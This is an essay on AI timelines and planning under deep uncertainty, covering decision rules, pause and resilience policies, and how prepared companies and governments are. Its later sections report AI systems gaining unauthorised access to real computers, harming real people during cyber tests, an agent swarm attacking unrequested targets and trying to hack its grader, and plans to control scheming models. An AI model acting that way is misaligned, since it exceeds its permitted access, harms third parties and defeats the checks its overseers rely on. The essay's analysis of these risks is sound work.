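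The advice to funders fits the AI safety field's present situation well in one respect, because Coefficient Giving's staff will find it hard to spend quickly if the stock-market listings bring in anything like the $40 billion a year that Stan reported. But money spent on hiring experienced people or helping them work faster is close to direct work, and a small donor can often find a project that needs funds this month. The argument from AI labour has also weakened. If AI already speeds up research at Anthropic as much as METR estimates, safety researchers can buy some useful AI labour now, and funders needn't wait until 2035 to pay for it.

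The distinction is less useful for people who can't start immediately. A student might be able to do little by the end of 2027, however neglected that scenario is. Taylor and MacAskill limit their advice about early work to people with a lot of relevant knowledge, a much smaller group than Greenblatt's "most people".

One reader of the note replied that the community pays far too little attention to medium and long timelines, perhaps because of social pressures. Ord had just proposed a similar claim as a debate topic on the Effective Altruism Forum. Another user suggested that it would be more useful to ask where the next $100,000 for AI safety should go. On Taylor and MacAskill's view, the best place for that money could still differ from the best place for the next experienced researcher.

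### Advice for people who want to improve what comes after

On this view, people working on trajectory impact should tentatively aim more than ten years ahead, perhaps at 2045. Taylor and MacAskill think humanity is more likely to avoid AI takeover if AI comes later, so improvements to the future are more likely to matter in that case. They give no figures, but if the chance of avoiding takeover were, for example, 50% in the 2027 scenario and 80% in the 2045 one, work aimed at 2027 would have to improve the future 1.6 times as much as work aimed at 2045 to be worth the same.

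They are unsure whether people can improve the future more at early or late dates. Researchers began studying some of the problems in depth only in the last few years, including AI-enabled coups and the gradual loss of human influence to AI systems, so they will understand the problems better in 2045. But AI safety researchers have unusually good access to the leading companies today. Some work there and can raise concerns that few other people share, such as whether AI systems might be conscious. They would probably have less influence over a government project, and less still over a Chinese one.

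"Trajectory impact" may be too broad for this advice. It includes preventing coups, but on Taylor's numbers the risk of an American coup is far higher in the early scenario. The chance that the United States dominates and such a coup follows is 0.85 × 0.22, or about 19%, in 2027, compared with 5.5% in 2035 and 2.5% in 2045. If a given effort removes a tenth of this risk in any of these years, it adds about 2.7 times as much to the value of the future in 2027 as in 2035, and ten times as much as in 2045. Takeover would have to be extremely likely in 2027 to cancel that advantage. So people working to prevent coups have a good reason to focus on the early scenario, unless they could remove a much larger share of the risk later.

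The advice to aim at later timelines applies much better to work on how people reflect on their values or how groups with different values can cooperate. This work depends on ideas that researchers have barely begun to develop and are unlikely to settle within a year.

How many people should do such work depends partly on how good the future would be by default. On MacAskill's estimates for the 2035 scenario, humanity would achieve less than 7% of the value it could, even if takeover risk were eliminated. On Taylor's, the figure is 27%. Greenblatt was unsure whether such work has more leverage if AI comes late. Taylor and MacAskill tentatively argue that it does, though Taylor's figures for coups count against this view.

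## The view that plans should hold up whatever the date

All the calculations so far need a probability that AI will arrive early. Some people distrust these probabilities so much that they prefer measures that make sense whenever AI arrives. Some of them want to halt the development of advanced AI, while others oppose most restrictions and want society to become better at absorbing shocks.

### Why some people distrust the probabilities

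The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that nobody has a sound basis for putting probabilities on AI risk. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of past ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards in the deck. For AI risk, there is neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

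This objection applies more strongly to estimates of the probability of a catastrophe than to forecasts of dates, because forecasters of dates can at least extrapolate measured trends and check their earlier predictions. When Kokotajlo and Erdil debated the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, their figures differed by a factor of about two and a half. But there is no record of earlier intelligence explosions either, and the trends can't establish whether one will happen.

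Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister who privately gives early arrival a 40% chance would still have to justify a restriction to citizens who give it 2%.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) that a plan is probably too fragile if every new forecast changes it. She has seen people give up projects that might have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. They treated the median forecast date as a deadline after which nothing would count, and ignored the good a project can do before it peaks.

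### Whether a pause works on any date

Elmore wants an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced models until it is safe to continue. She argues this makes sense even if AI is progressing faster than people think, because the demand doesn't depend on exactly how capable AI has become. Michael Dickens, a commenter on the post, thought an international treaty to slow all developers at once would work in more futures than any other plan, though he admitted it would be hard to achieve.

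Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, reason similarly in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online material for their book. They say the decisive breakthrough may be ten years away or come tomorrow, and that humanity should react soon because it may not get much more warning. This argument works without a median date as long as there is some probability that the breakthrough will come soon. If everyone knew that dangerous AI was at least fifty years away, not knowing the exact year would be no reason to hurry.

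Several commenters replied to Elmore that a campaign for a pause depends on dates too. Levin pointed out that campaigners need to know whether the current American administration will make the most important decisions. Another commenter asked how quickly a campaign should spend its money, and whether "warning shots" (smaller disasters that alarm the public) would come while people could still respond.

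One reader cited the researcher Carl Shulman's worry that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest. Elmore answered that trying to time the demand is too clever. She thinks people need time to get used to the idea, so that they will already see a pause as the remedy when something goes wrong. She also thinks a movement gains influence by using the influence it has. Another commenter supported her by noting that American presidents tend to win more votes in Congress after winning earlier ones. But this is evidence about politicians who win, and a campaign that keeps losing may not gain any influence.

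Another reply was that governments are very unlikely to agree to a pause until the public is much more worried, so early campaigning mainly lays the groundwork. This weakens Shulman's objection, since campaigners have little political capital to waste. It also makes a pause depend more on the date, because campaigners may not finish the groundwork if AI comes very soon.

The AI researcher Neel Nanda suggested a sensible limit to Elmore's argument. He thought it mattered for decisions whether AI was two, five, twenty or many more years away, but that finer distinctions often didn't matter. A campaigner can ignore the difference between 2029 and 2030, but the same plan is unlikely to be best for both 2027 and 2045. A measure that would do some good whenever AI arrives may still be a poor use of effort for some arrival dates.

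### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions were wrong. They recommend resilience, which means acting now so society can limit the damage when something unexpected happens. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they contrast resilience with "the false comfort of prediction".

They sort resilience measures into four groups and call the first three "no regret" policies:

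- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, for example through more technical expertise in government and more research on AI risks;
- direct defences, including early warning systems, compulsory reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI widely, for example by releasing models openly and encouraging competition.

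Narayanan and Kapoor accept that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still spread it cautiously for now and prepare to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. This plan fails their own test of robustness because it makes sense only if superintelligence is unlikely to arrive before governments can change course, which is a judgement about timelines.

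They also reject nonproliferation, their term for keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They argue that too many organisations already know how to build capable models, and that if everyone relies on one barrier, a single leak can defeat it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they estimate that such restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most. They would rather help schools, hospitals and power grid operators find their own security flaws, and improve screening of synthetic biology orders.

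A few extra months matter much more if AI comes early. Three more months are trivial if a dangerous capability is twenty years away, but if it is one year away, they give defenders a quarter more time. Resilience also takes time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government has done little to build it so far, because that would require new laws, funding and coordination among many agencies, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few companies. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, much of this work will barely have started.

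Elmore therefore recommends almost the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor do, though both sides present their policies as robust. Her pause makes sense for many dates if advanced AI is extremely dangerous, while their measures do if people will remain in control of AI. Both policies depend less on the date than on an assumption about what AI will be like, and people who disagree about that assumption would still have to argue about it if they talked less about timelines.

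People who disagree about timelines could still agree on some measures. Early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection would help a government enforce a pause and manage ordinary accidents. These measures are worth having on almost any forecast, but they are unlikely to be enough if superintelligence is close.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments deciding whether to wait until they know which assumption is right face an "evidence dilemma", according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

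The review shows how quickly evidence can become outdated. It appeared in February 2026 and relied on work published before December 2025. It reported that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. Soon afterwards, Greenblatt described far longer projects. Those projects were all easy to check, so the figures measure different things, but a minister who had planned around the half-hour figure would still have been badly misled. Evidence can also be misleading from the start. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers may release a system without noticing its dangerous capabilities.

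*Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated*, a post its author has since disowned, applies to AI an older dilemma made famous by David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology. People often intervene either before they know enough or after the technology has become hard to change. Collingridge's answer was to proceed step by step and prefer policies that governments can reverse.

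Reversible policies limit the damage from acting too early but do less about the damage from acting too late. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence accumulates. Closing borders may contain an epidemic in its first days, when little is known about the disease, but not after it has spread everywhere. The analogy favours early action only where a harm is likely to spread and hard to undo. AI takeover would fit that description, but governments can later correct many of the harms that worry Narayanan and Kapoor, such as unfair hiring software.

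Governments can also seek better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments fund research on how criminals actually use AI, and judge every AI policy partly by how much people will learn from it. This eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to decide what to do before the results come in.

### Choosing without a probability

AI timelines are a clear example of deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a book from the research organisation RAND, defines this as a situation in which analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, how the world works, how probable the outcomes are or how to value them. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such situations.

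Suppose a funder can choose between a plan that concentrates on early arrival, one that concentrates on late arrival, and one that splits the money between them. The table gives invented figures for each plan's chance of success in each case. The split does slightly better than the average of the other two plans, because the funder can pick the best projects of both kinds.

| Plan | Success if AI is early | Success if AI is late | Worst case | Largest regret |
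|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-focused | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Late-focused | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Split | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The maximin rule is to choose the plan with the best worst case. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed it, in the equivalent form of minimising the largest loss, in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), and considered it generally reasonable when an experimenter doesn't know the probabilities. All three plans do worst if AI comes early, so the choice under maximin depends only on the early figures, and the early-focused plan wins whether the chance of early arrival is 90% or 1%. If that chance is 5%, the early-focused plan has an overall success rate of 59%, compared with 77% for the late-focused one, which is a lot to give up for protection against an unlikely case.

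Leonard Savage, another statistician, developed a rule based on regret, and discussed it in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). A plan's regret in a scenario is the gap between its result and the best result any available plan could have achieved there:

regret(plan, scenario) = best available result in the scenario − the plan's result.

Under minimax regret, a planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far a plan's chance of success falls below that of the best plan. The early-focused plan has no regret if AI arrives early but a regret of 20 percentage points if it arrives late, and the reverse is true of the late-focused plan. The split has a regret of only 8 points in either case, so a planner following this rule would choose it. Whatever the probability of early arrival, the split's overall chance of success is at most 8 points below the best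 plan's, while that of either specialised plan could be up to 20 points below.

Expected value needs a probability. If *p* is the chance that AI comes early, the overall chances of success are

- early-focused: 0.60 − 0.20*p*;
- split: 0.72 − 0.40*p*;
- late-focused: 0.80 − 0.60*p*.

The split is best only if *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. Below 0.4 the funder should choose the late-focused plan, and above 0.6 the early-focused one. At Ord's one-in-five chance, the late-focused plan succeeds 68% of the time and the split 64%. Ord's case for a portfolio in Forethought's essay therefore needs assumptions that this example lacks, such as returns that diminish faster or work that can't wait.

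### The weaknesses of regret

The plan that minimax regret selects can depend on options that nobody chooses, even though the rule looks like a sensible compromise here. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme with a 0.60 chance of success if AI is early and 0.30 if it is late. The best available result in the early case is now 0.60, so the split's regret there rises from 0.08 to 0.28. The early-focused plan's largest regret is still 0.20, and the crash programme's is 0.50. The rule therefore now selects the early-focused plan instead of the split, although the funder has rejected the crash programme and the other plans have not changed.

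Savage knew the rule had faults. According to Lempert and colleagues, he noted that group members can manipulate the outcome by lying about the weights they give to different futures. The rule also gives a view the same importance whether one person holds it or a thousand do, and it can be too sensitive to improbable disasters. He recommended it as a rule of thumb for people who were vague about the probabilities but agreed that some plan's largest possible loss was acceptably small. A loss of eight percentage points may be acceptable when a company launches a product, but if success means that humanity survives, many people would want to think harder about the probabilities before accepting it.

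### Using a range of probabilities

Planners often know something about a probability without knowing it exactly. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 1986, final version 1989) develops a decision rule for this situation. It begins with an experiment proposed by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also contains 100 red and black balls, but in an unknown proportion. People who can win $100 by naming the colour of a ball drawn from an urn don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A.

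No single probability explains this. If someone avoids betting on black from urn B because they think fewer than half its balls are black, they should be eager to bet on red. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by the worst of them. If the share of red balls in urn B could be anything from 30% to 70%, the worst expected payoff is $30 for either colour, compared with $50 in urn A.

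In general, the value of an option *f* is its lowest expected utility over a set *C* of probability distributions:

*V*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)].

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if they considered a set of probabilities and chose the option whose lowest expected utility across that set is highest. One condition is uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either. The theorem doesn't determine which probabilities belong in the set, so two people can follow the rule perfectly and still disagree because one includes more alarming forecasts.

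In the funder's case, every plan does better if AI is late, so the worst probability is always the highest one in the set.

| Highest probability of early arrival considered | Early-focused | Split | Late-focused | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.59 | Late-focused |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | Split |
| 65% | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 | Early-focused |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 | Early-focused |

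The rule gives the same answer as maximin if the funder considers every probability from 0 to 100%, and the same answer as expected value if it considers only one. Between these extremes, the rule is far more reasonable than maximin, but it is lopsided because it uses only the highest probability in the range. A funder who accepts the 35–65% range from Lifland and colleagues would choose as if the probability were 65%. Adding ten forecasters who say 5% would not change that choice, but adding one who says 80% would make the funder act as if the probability were 80%.

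*Objective and Subjective Rationality* separates this cautious rule from a stricter test, under which one option beats another only if it does at least as well at every probability in the set. If the chance of early arrival ranges from 20% to 50%, the split beats the early-focused plan on this test because it does better throughout the range. It doesn't beat the late-focused plan, which does better when the chance is below 40%. The cautious rule still chooses the split, but people who think early arrival has only a 20% chance have a good reason to object.

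A measure "for any date" should have to pass this stricter test. Elmore's supporters would need to show that campaigning for a pause does at least as much good as the alternatives under every credible forecast. Showing that a pause would be useful on each date isn't enough, since even the late-focused plan has some chance of success if AI comes early.

### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues propose a method that relies less on a single rule. They call a strategy robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, judged by the values of everyone involved. Analysts list the possible actions, the uncertainties, the measures of success and how these might be related. A computer then generates hundreds to millions of scenarios and calculates how much regret each strategy produces. It searches for futures in which a promising strategy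 fails. People use these failures to redesign the strategy, and the computer searches again.

Analysts usually compare an early AI scenario with a late one, but they could also vary the speed of takeoff, the leading country, the difficulty of alignment and the public's reaction. The review by Bengio and colleagues includes four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress. Lempert and colleagues would consider four too few, because they think any small set of stories about the future is bound to be wrong.

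Robust strategies are often adaptive. When Lempert and colleagues tried the method on global economic development and the environment, they found that no fixed strategy was robust and turned to ones that could respond to events. A funder might begin with the split and move money to early-focused work if a measure such as METR's estimate of research acceleration passed an agreed level. This plan works only if the signal comes early enough for the funder to spend the money well. Lempert and colleagues also warn that people can pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices.

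They still suggest using probabilities, but late in an analysis, when only a few important uncertainties remain, to ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. For the funder, the conclusion changes if the chance of early arrival is below 40% or above 60%. People who disagree about whether that chance is 45% or 55% can therefore stop arguing and choose the split, but if they disagree about whether it is 20% or 65%, they still have to settle the matter or find a better plan.

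### Whether the worst case justifies acting as if AI were imminent

Maximin chose the early-focused plan whatever the probability of early arrival, as if early arrival were certain, but only because the table has just one early scenario. If AI arrived next month, the world would be even less prepared, and perhaps every plan would have the same 5% chance of success. The worst case would then be 5% for every plan, and maximin would give the funder no reason to prefer early-focused work to late-focused work or to doing nothing.

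The funder could break the tie by looking at the next-worst case, but this leads to strange choices. Suppose that, compared with the early-focused plan, an emergency plan would raise the chance of success from 6% to 7% if AI arrived in three months, but lower it from 40% to 15% in the original early scenario and from 60% to 20% in the late one. Under maximin with this tie-break, the funder would choose the emergency plan because it improves the worst case in which anyone can make a difference. On expected value, the emergency plan would be worth choosing only if arrival in three months were more than 96% likely, even if the original early scenario were the only alternative.

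A worst-case rule gives no reason to stop at 2027 or 2028. Someone following it would plan for earlier and earlier dates until no plan could help, and the last plans they made before reaching that point would be desperate. Anyone who uses the rule to defend a three-year plan therefore has to explain why they aren't making a three-month plan.

The best reply is that planners should consider only credible scenarios that they can influence. Engineers, for example, design bridges for severe storms and earthquakes, but not for asteroid strikes. With this limit, a planner can leave out the arrival of advanced AI next month and still prepare seriously for its arrival in two years.

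Minimax regret already meets part of this requirement. If every plan has a 5% chance of success should AI arrive next month, no plan has any regret in that scenario, so the scenario can't affect the choice. But the rule still needs a minimum credibility for the scenarios it considers. Suppose a campaign at one AI company would raise the chance of success from 5% to 60% if AI arrived in three months, but would leave it 50 percentage points below the best plan's if AI arrived late. Every other plan has a maximum regret of at least 55 points, compared with 50 for the campaign, so minimax regret selects the campaign even if the chance of AI arriving that soon is one in a million.

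Lempert and colleagues also need a way to exclude futures, because a set containing every imaginable future couldn't support any argument about policy. They define a plausible future as one that available information can't refute. As an example of useful knowledge, they suggest that average economic growth is unlikely to exceed 4% a year over the century. But "unlikely" is a judgement of probability, and many people who expect transformative AI also expect much faster growth. An analyst who had applied this limit in 2003 might have excluded the scenarios that worry these people.

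Limiting maximin to credible scenarios therefore makes it depend on probability again, because someone has to decide how probable a scenario must be before it counts. Under maximin, that cutoff can determine which plan is chosen. If it is 5%, a funder who puts early arrival at 6% chooses the early-focused plan, while one who puts it at 4% excludes that scenario and chooses the late-focused plan. The late-focused plan would have the higher expected value at both figures.

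Requiring that people can influence a scenario brings back leverage, at least as a minimum threshold. Planners who use probability and leverage to decide which scenarios count need a reason to ignore them when deciding how much each scenario counts. Distrust of exact figures is a good reason to use a range such as 20–50%, but not to treat a 6% chance and a 60% chance alike.

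## Whether early arrival is more dangerous, and how unprepared the world is

The case for favouring early scenarios starts from the claims that the world will be less prepared if AI comes sooner, and that AI is more dangerous when the world is less prepared. Late arrival could be safer for two separate reasons. People might use the extra years well, or AI might be late because it is hard to improve, in which case it would probably also keep improving slowly once it could do its own research. Both reasons count when comparing scenarios, but someone who wants to delay AI on purpose can rely only on the first.

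### What extra years could add

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He expected each further year of alignment research to lower that risk by about one percentage point. He guessed that the decline would be roughly linear because researchers would use up the easiest ideas first, but there would be more researchers each year, and they could experiment on systems more like a superintelligence.

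On that line, the risk is 45% in 2027, 37% in 2035 and 27% in 2045, which makes arrival in 2027 only about 1.2 times as dangerous as arrival in 2035. McAleese called his figures very uncertain, and they are four years old. Still, someone can believe in steady progress on safety without believing that early arrival is several times more dangerous.

Governments could also learn from another decade of using AI at about today's level, which could improve their decisions and strengthen defences against pandemics. But the same systems could spread misinformation or help someone design a pathogen, so Forethought only weakly expects their wider use to do more good than harm.

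A slower takeoff may matter more than how early AI arrives or how prepared the world is. The most promising plans for preventing AI takeover use weaker AI systems that developers trust to help train and monitor stronger ones and to protect important computers from them. This works best if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last. In a very fast takeoff, the new systems would soon be far more capable than the trusted ones.

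But Forethought expects a slower takeoff at later dates partly because a late arrival would be evidence that AI is hard to improve. If each improvement is difficult and expensive, AI will arrive late and takeoff will be slow. A pause doesn't make those improvements any harder to find, so it wouldn't slow takeoff in the same way and could even speed it up.

### What extra years could cost

If chipmakers kept producing better and cheaper chips during a pause on AI training, developers would restart with a large stock of unused computing power, known as a hardware overhang, and might quickly make up the lost progress. McAleese worried mainly that an overhang would let in more competitors. As computing gets cheaper, smaller teams can afford to build dangerous systems, and they are less likely to have safety staff or attract inspectors' attention. In the worst case, he imagined someone building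 a superintelligence on a personal computer.

In 2023, people debating online whether short timelines were bad tried to weigh this effect. One estimate was that bringing AI's visible progress forward by a year would bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year, because investment, chip production and the training of new researchers also take time. By the same reasoning, delaying that progress by a year would add a year at the start but remove half a year near the end, when safety researchers have better models to study. If time near the end is worth twice as much, the delay has no net benefit.

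Other dangers also add up while people wait for advanced AI. McAleese distinguishes state risks, which accumulate for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from step risks, which come all at once with an event such as the invention of a new technology. Using figures from Ord's *The Precipice*, he puts state risks such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change at about 0.003% a year in total. That is roughly 1/300 of the one-percentage-point reduction in AI risk he expects from each year of alignment research.

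New technologies other than AI are a bigger worry, especially engineered pandemics. Ord's figures for them add up to about 8% over the century, or 0.08 percentage points a year if spread evenly. Even if a safe superintelligence would have removed all of this risk, delaying it by a year would still reduce risk about twelve times as much as it added. Forethought thinks the years before superintelligence could be unusually dangerous, but the whole century's risk from these technologies would have to fall within the last eight years or so before superintelligence to cancel the reduction McAleese estimates.

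Delay could also lead developers to abandon a relatively safe way of building AI. They first train today's models on human writing, which gives the models a deep understanding of human values and probably makes it easier to train them to act on those values. Forethought contrasts this with training an AI from scratch to win strategy games. AI that arrives in 2027 will almost certainly come from the present approach, but by 2045 a stranger one may have replaced it. This is the best reason to think early arrival could be less dangerous, although models trained on human writing have already misbehaved seriously.

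### The years just before the danger

How much a year's delay helps depends on when it comes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 but now wants AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares aligning the models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Those models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Today's models can, and he thinks one or two extra years of work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

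Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei's stake in the race doesn't make the comparison with bacteria wrong, but the comparison does understate the value of early work. Researchers could learn how small models work inside without waiting for powerful ones, and much of that research has to be done in sequence, so they couldn't have fit it into the last two years.

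If Amodei is broadly right, the date AI arrives is a poor measure of how prepared people will be. They might be better prepared for AI in 2030, after three years of studying nearly dangerous models, than for AI that appears suddenly in 2040. For this reason, some people in 2023 thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. In the forecasts for 2027, however, AI is already speeding up its own development, so people would have little time to prepare either before takeoff or during it.

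### What the companies had ready

In January 2025, Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, asked what companies would do if AI could replace their top researchers by 2027. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found the published ideas insufficient. He imagined a company that would carry out any plan he gave it but wouldn't accept more than three months' delay. At a minimum, he thought, it would have to achieve two things:

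- keep its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) safe from thieves and from the model itself, which might copy them elsewhere;
- make sure that the first AI to speed up research greatly, perhaps tenfold, isn't successfully scheming, which means secretly working against its developers.

To get there, he wanted companies to keep their models reasoning in text that people can read, monitor that text closely, and develop controls that would work even if a model were scheming. He compared this to fitting a car with brakes before considering seatbelts or airbags. One reader objected that because the plan assumed governments would not intervene, it left out work that might persuade them to.

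Hobbhahn's forecast has held up well. He expected AI to complete eight-hour engineering tasks reliably in 2026, and Greenblatt has since described systems that complete far longer ones when the results are easy to check.

Companies have published a good deal since then, though more about the risks of current models than about plans for the next ones. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. In February 2026, METR began a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and reported on it in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists its own limitations. For instance, models may have stronger hidden abilities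 and recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

The AI Futures Project has come closer to what Hobbhahn asked for by publishing its own plans. One reader complained that the project gave too little thought to the possibility that AI's self-improvement stalls or slows.

There is little public evidence that any company could meet Hobbhahn's requirement about scheming. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they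 thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. Jurkovic, who judged current risk to be low, nonetheless suggests a median arrival date of early 2028 for superintelligence.

Safety that depends on models being weak disappears when they become strong, whether that happens in 2027 or 2040. Evaluators are also losing the ability to tell how strong the models are. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. In its November *Review of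 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### What governments had ready

In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it was deeply unclear whether society's political systems were mature enough for the power AI would bring, and events during the rest of the year did little to resolve that doubt.

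The European Union has a broad AI law but has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers before most of those duties apply. The duties mainly concern uses such as hiring and lending, so they would have done little to prevent an AI takeover even without the delay. But the postponement shows how slowly governments can move, even after passing a law.

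Six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House is considering whether to make it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

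By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with the same sort of access as employees. The White House had also taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the hotline and proposes legislation with audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. His speed limit is only an outline for a law, so it may well come too late for AI that arrives in 2027.

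### Whether preparation waits for accidents

Later arrival is almost automatically safer if institutions prepare steadily, but if they act only after something has visibly gone wrong, extra years may help little until accidents begin. The events of 2026 fit the second pattern better, though not perfectly.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

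In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). All these models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so 9 in 43 isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use.

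In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two flaws in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both flaws in earlier documents about its models. It announced changes to its practices a month after disclosing the first incidents. The UK institute no longer gives models open internet access by default in these tests.

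In 2025, Hobbhahn suggested that someone analyse 100 million real model responses for signs of scheming, and thought this would take little effort. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, but for signs of internet access rather than scheming, and only after its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed an incident.

An accident also helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down. In the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. But his other reason was the speed of AI progress. The White House accord and the hotline also followed the summer's incidents, but the timing alone doesn't show that the incidents caused them.

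People learned more from these accidents because some had prepared. METR had begun working with the companies months earlier, and Anthropic found the transcripts of its fourth incident while gathering material to share with METR. Without an outside evaluator, Anthropic might have taken longer to find them. Quiet years can therefore be useful if people spend them building organisations that notice trouble.

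But Anthropic took until August to find the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had also overlooked an eleven-month gap in an automated filter against help with chemical and biological weapons. In September, Amodei feared that within 6–12 months, a swarm as misaligned as the one in the Hugging Face incident could take control of computers across the entire internet. If he is right, a far worse problem could develop in the time a company takes to discover an existing one.

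These accidents came with capable models, so ten years of stagnation might produce few of them and teach institutions little. Institutions would learn more in the period between the first serious accidents and AI that nobody can stop. If AI arrives in 2027, that period will be very short, which supports the claim that the world would be badly prepared then but is weaker evidence that it would be well prepared in 2040.

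### How much of the total danger is early

Delaney argues that if the overall risk from AI is low, much of it probably comes from unusually early arrival. On this view, people who expect humanity to handle AI well given enough time should worry mainly about cases where it has too little time.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 30%, and an 80% chance that it arrives late, in which case the risk is 5%. The early scenario contributes 6 percentage points of risk (0.2 × 0.3), and the late one contributes 4 (0.8 × 0.05). The early scenario therefore accounts for 60% of the 10% total risk, even though it is only a quarter as likely as the late one.

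If *p* is the probability of early arrival and *r*(E) and *r*(L) are the risks in the early and late scenarios, the early share of the total is

*p* × *r*(E) / (*p* × *r*(E) + (1 − *p*) × *r*(L)).

The table shows how this share changes with the assumptions. The fourth row uses the risks for 2027 and 2035 on McAleese's line.

| Chance of early arrival | Risk if early | Risk if late | Total risk | Early share of total |
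|---|---|---|---|---|
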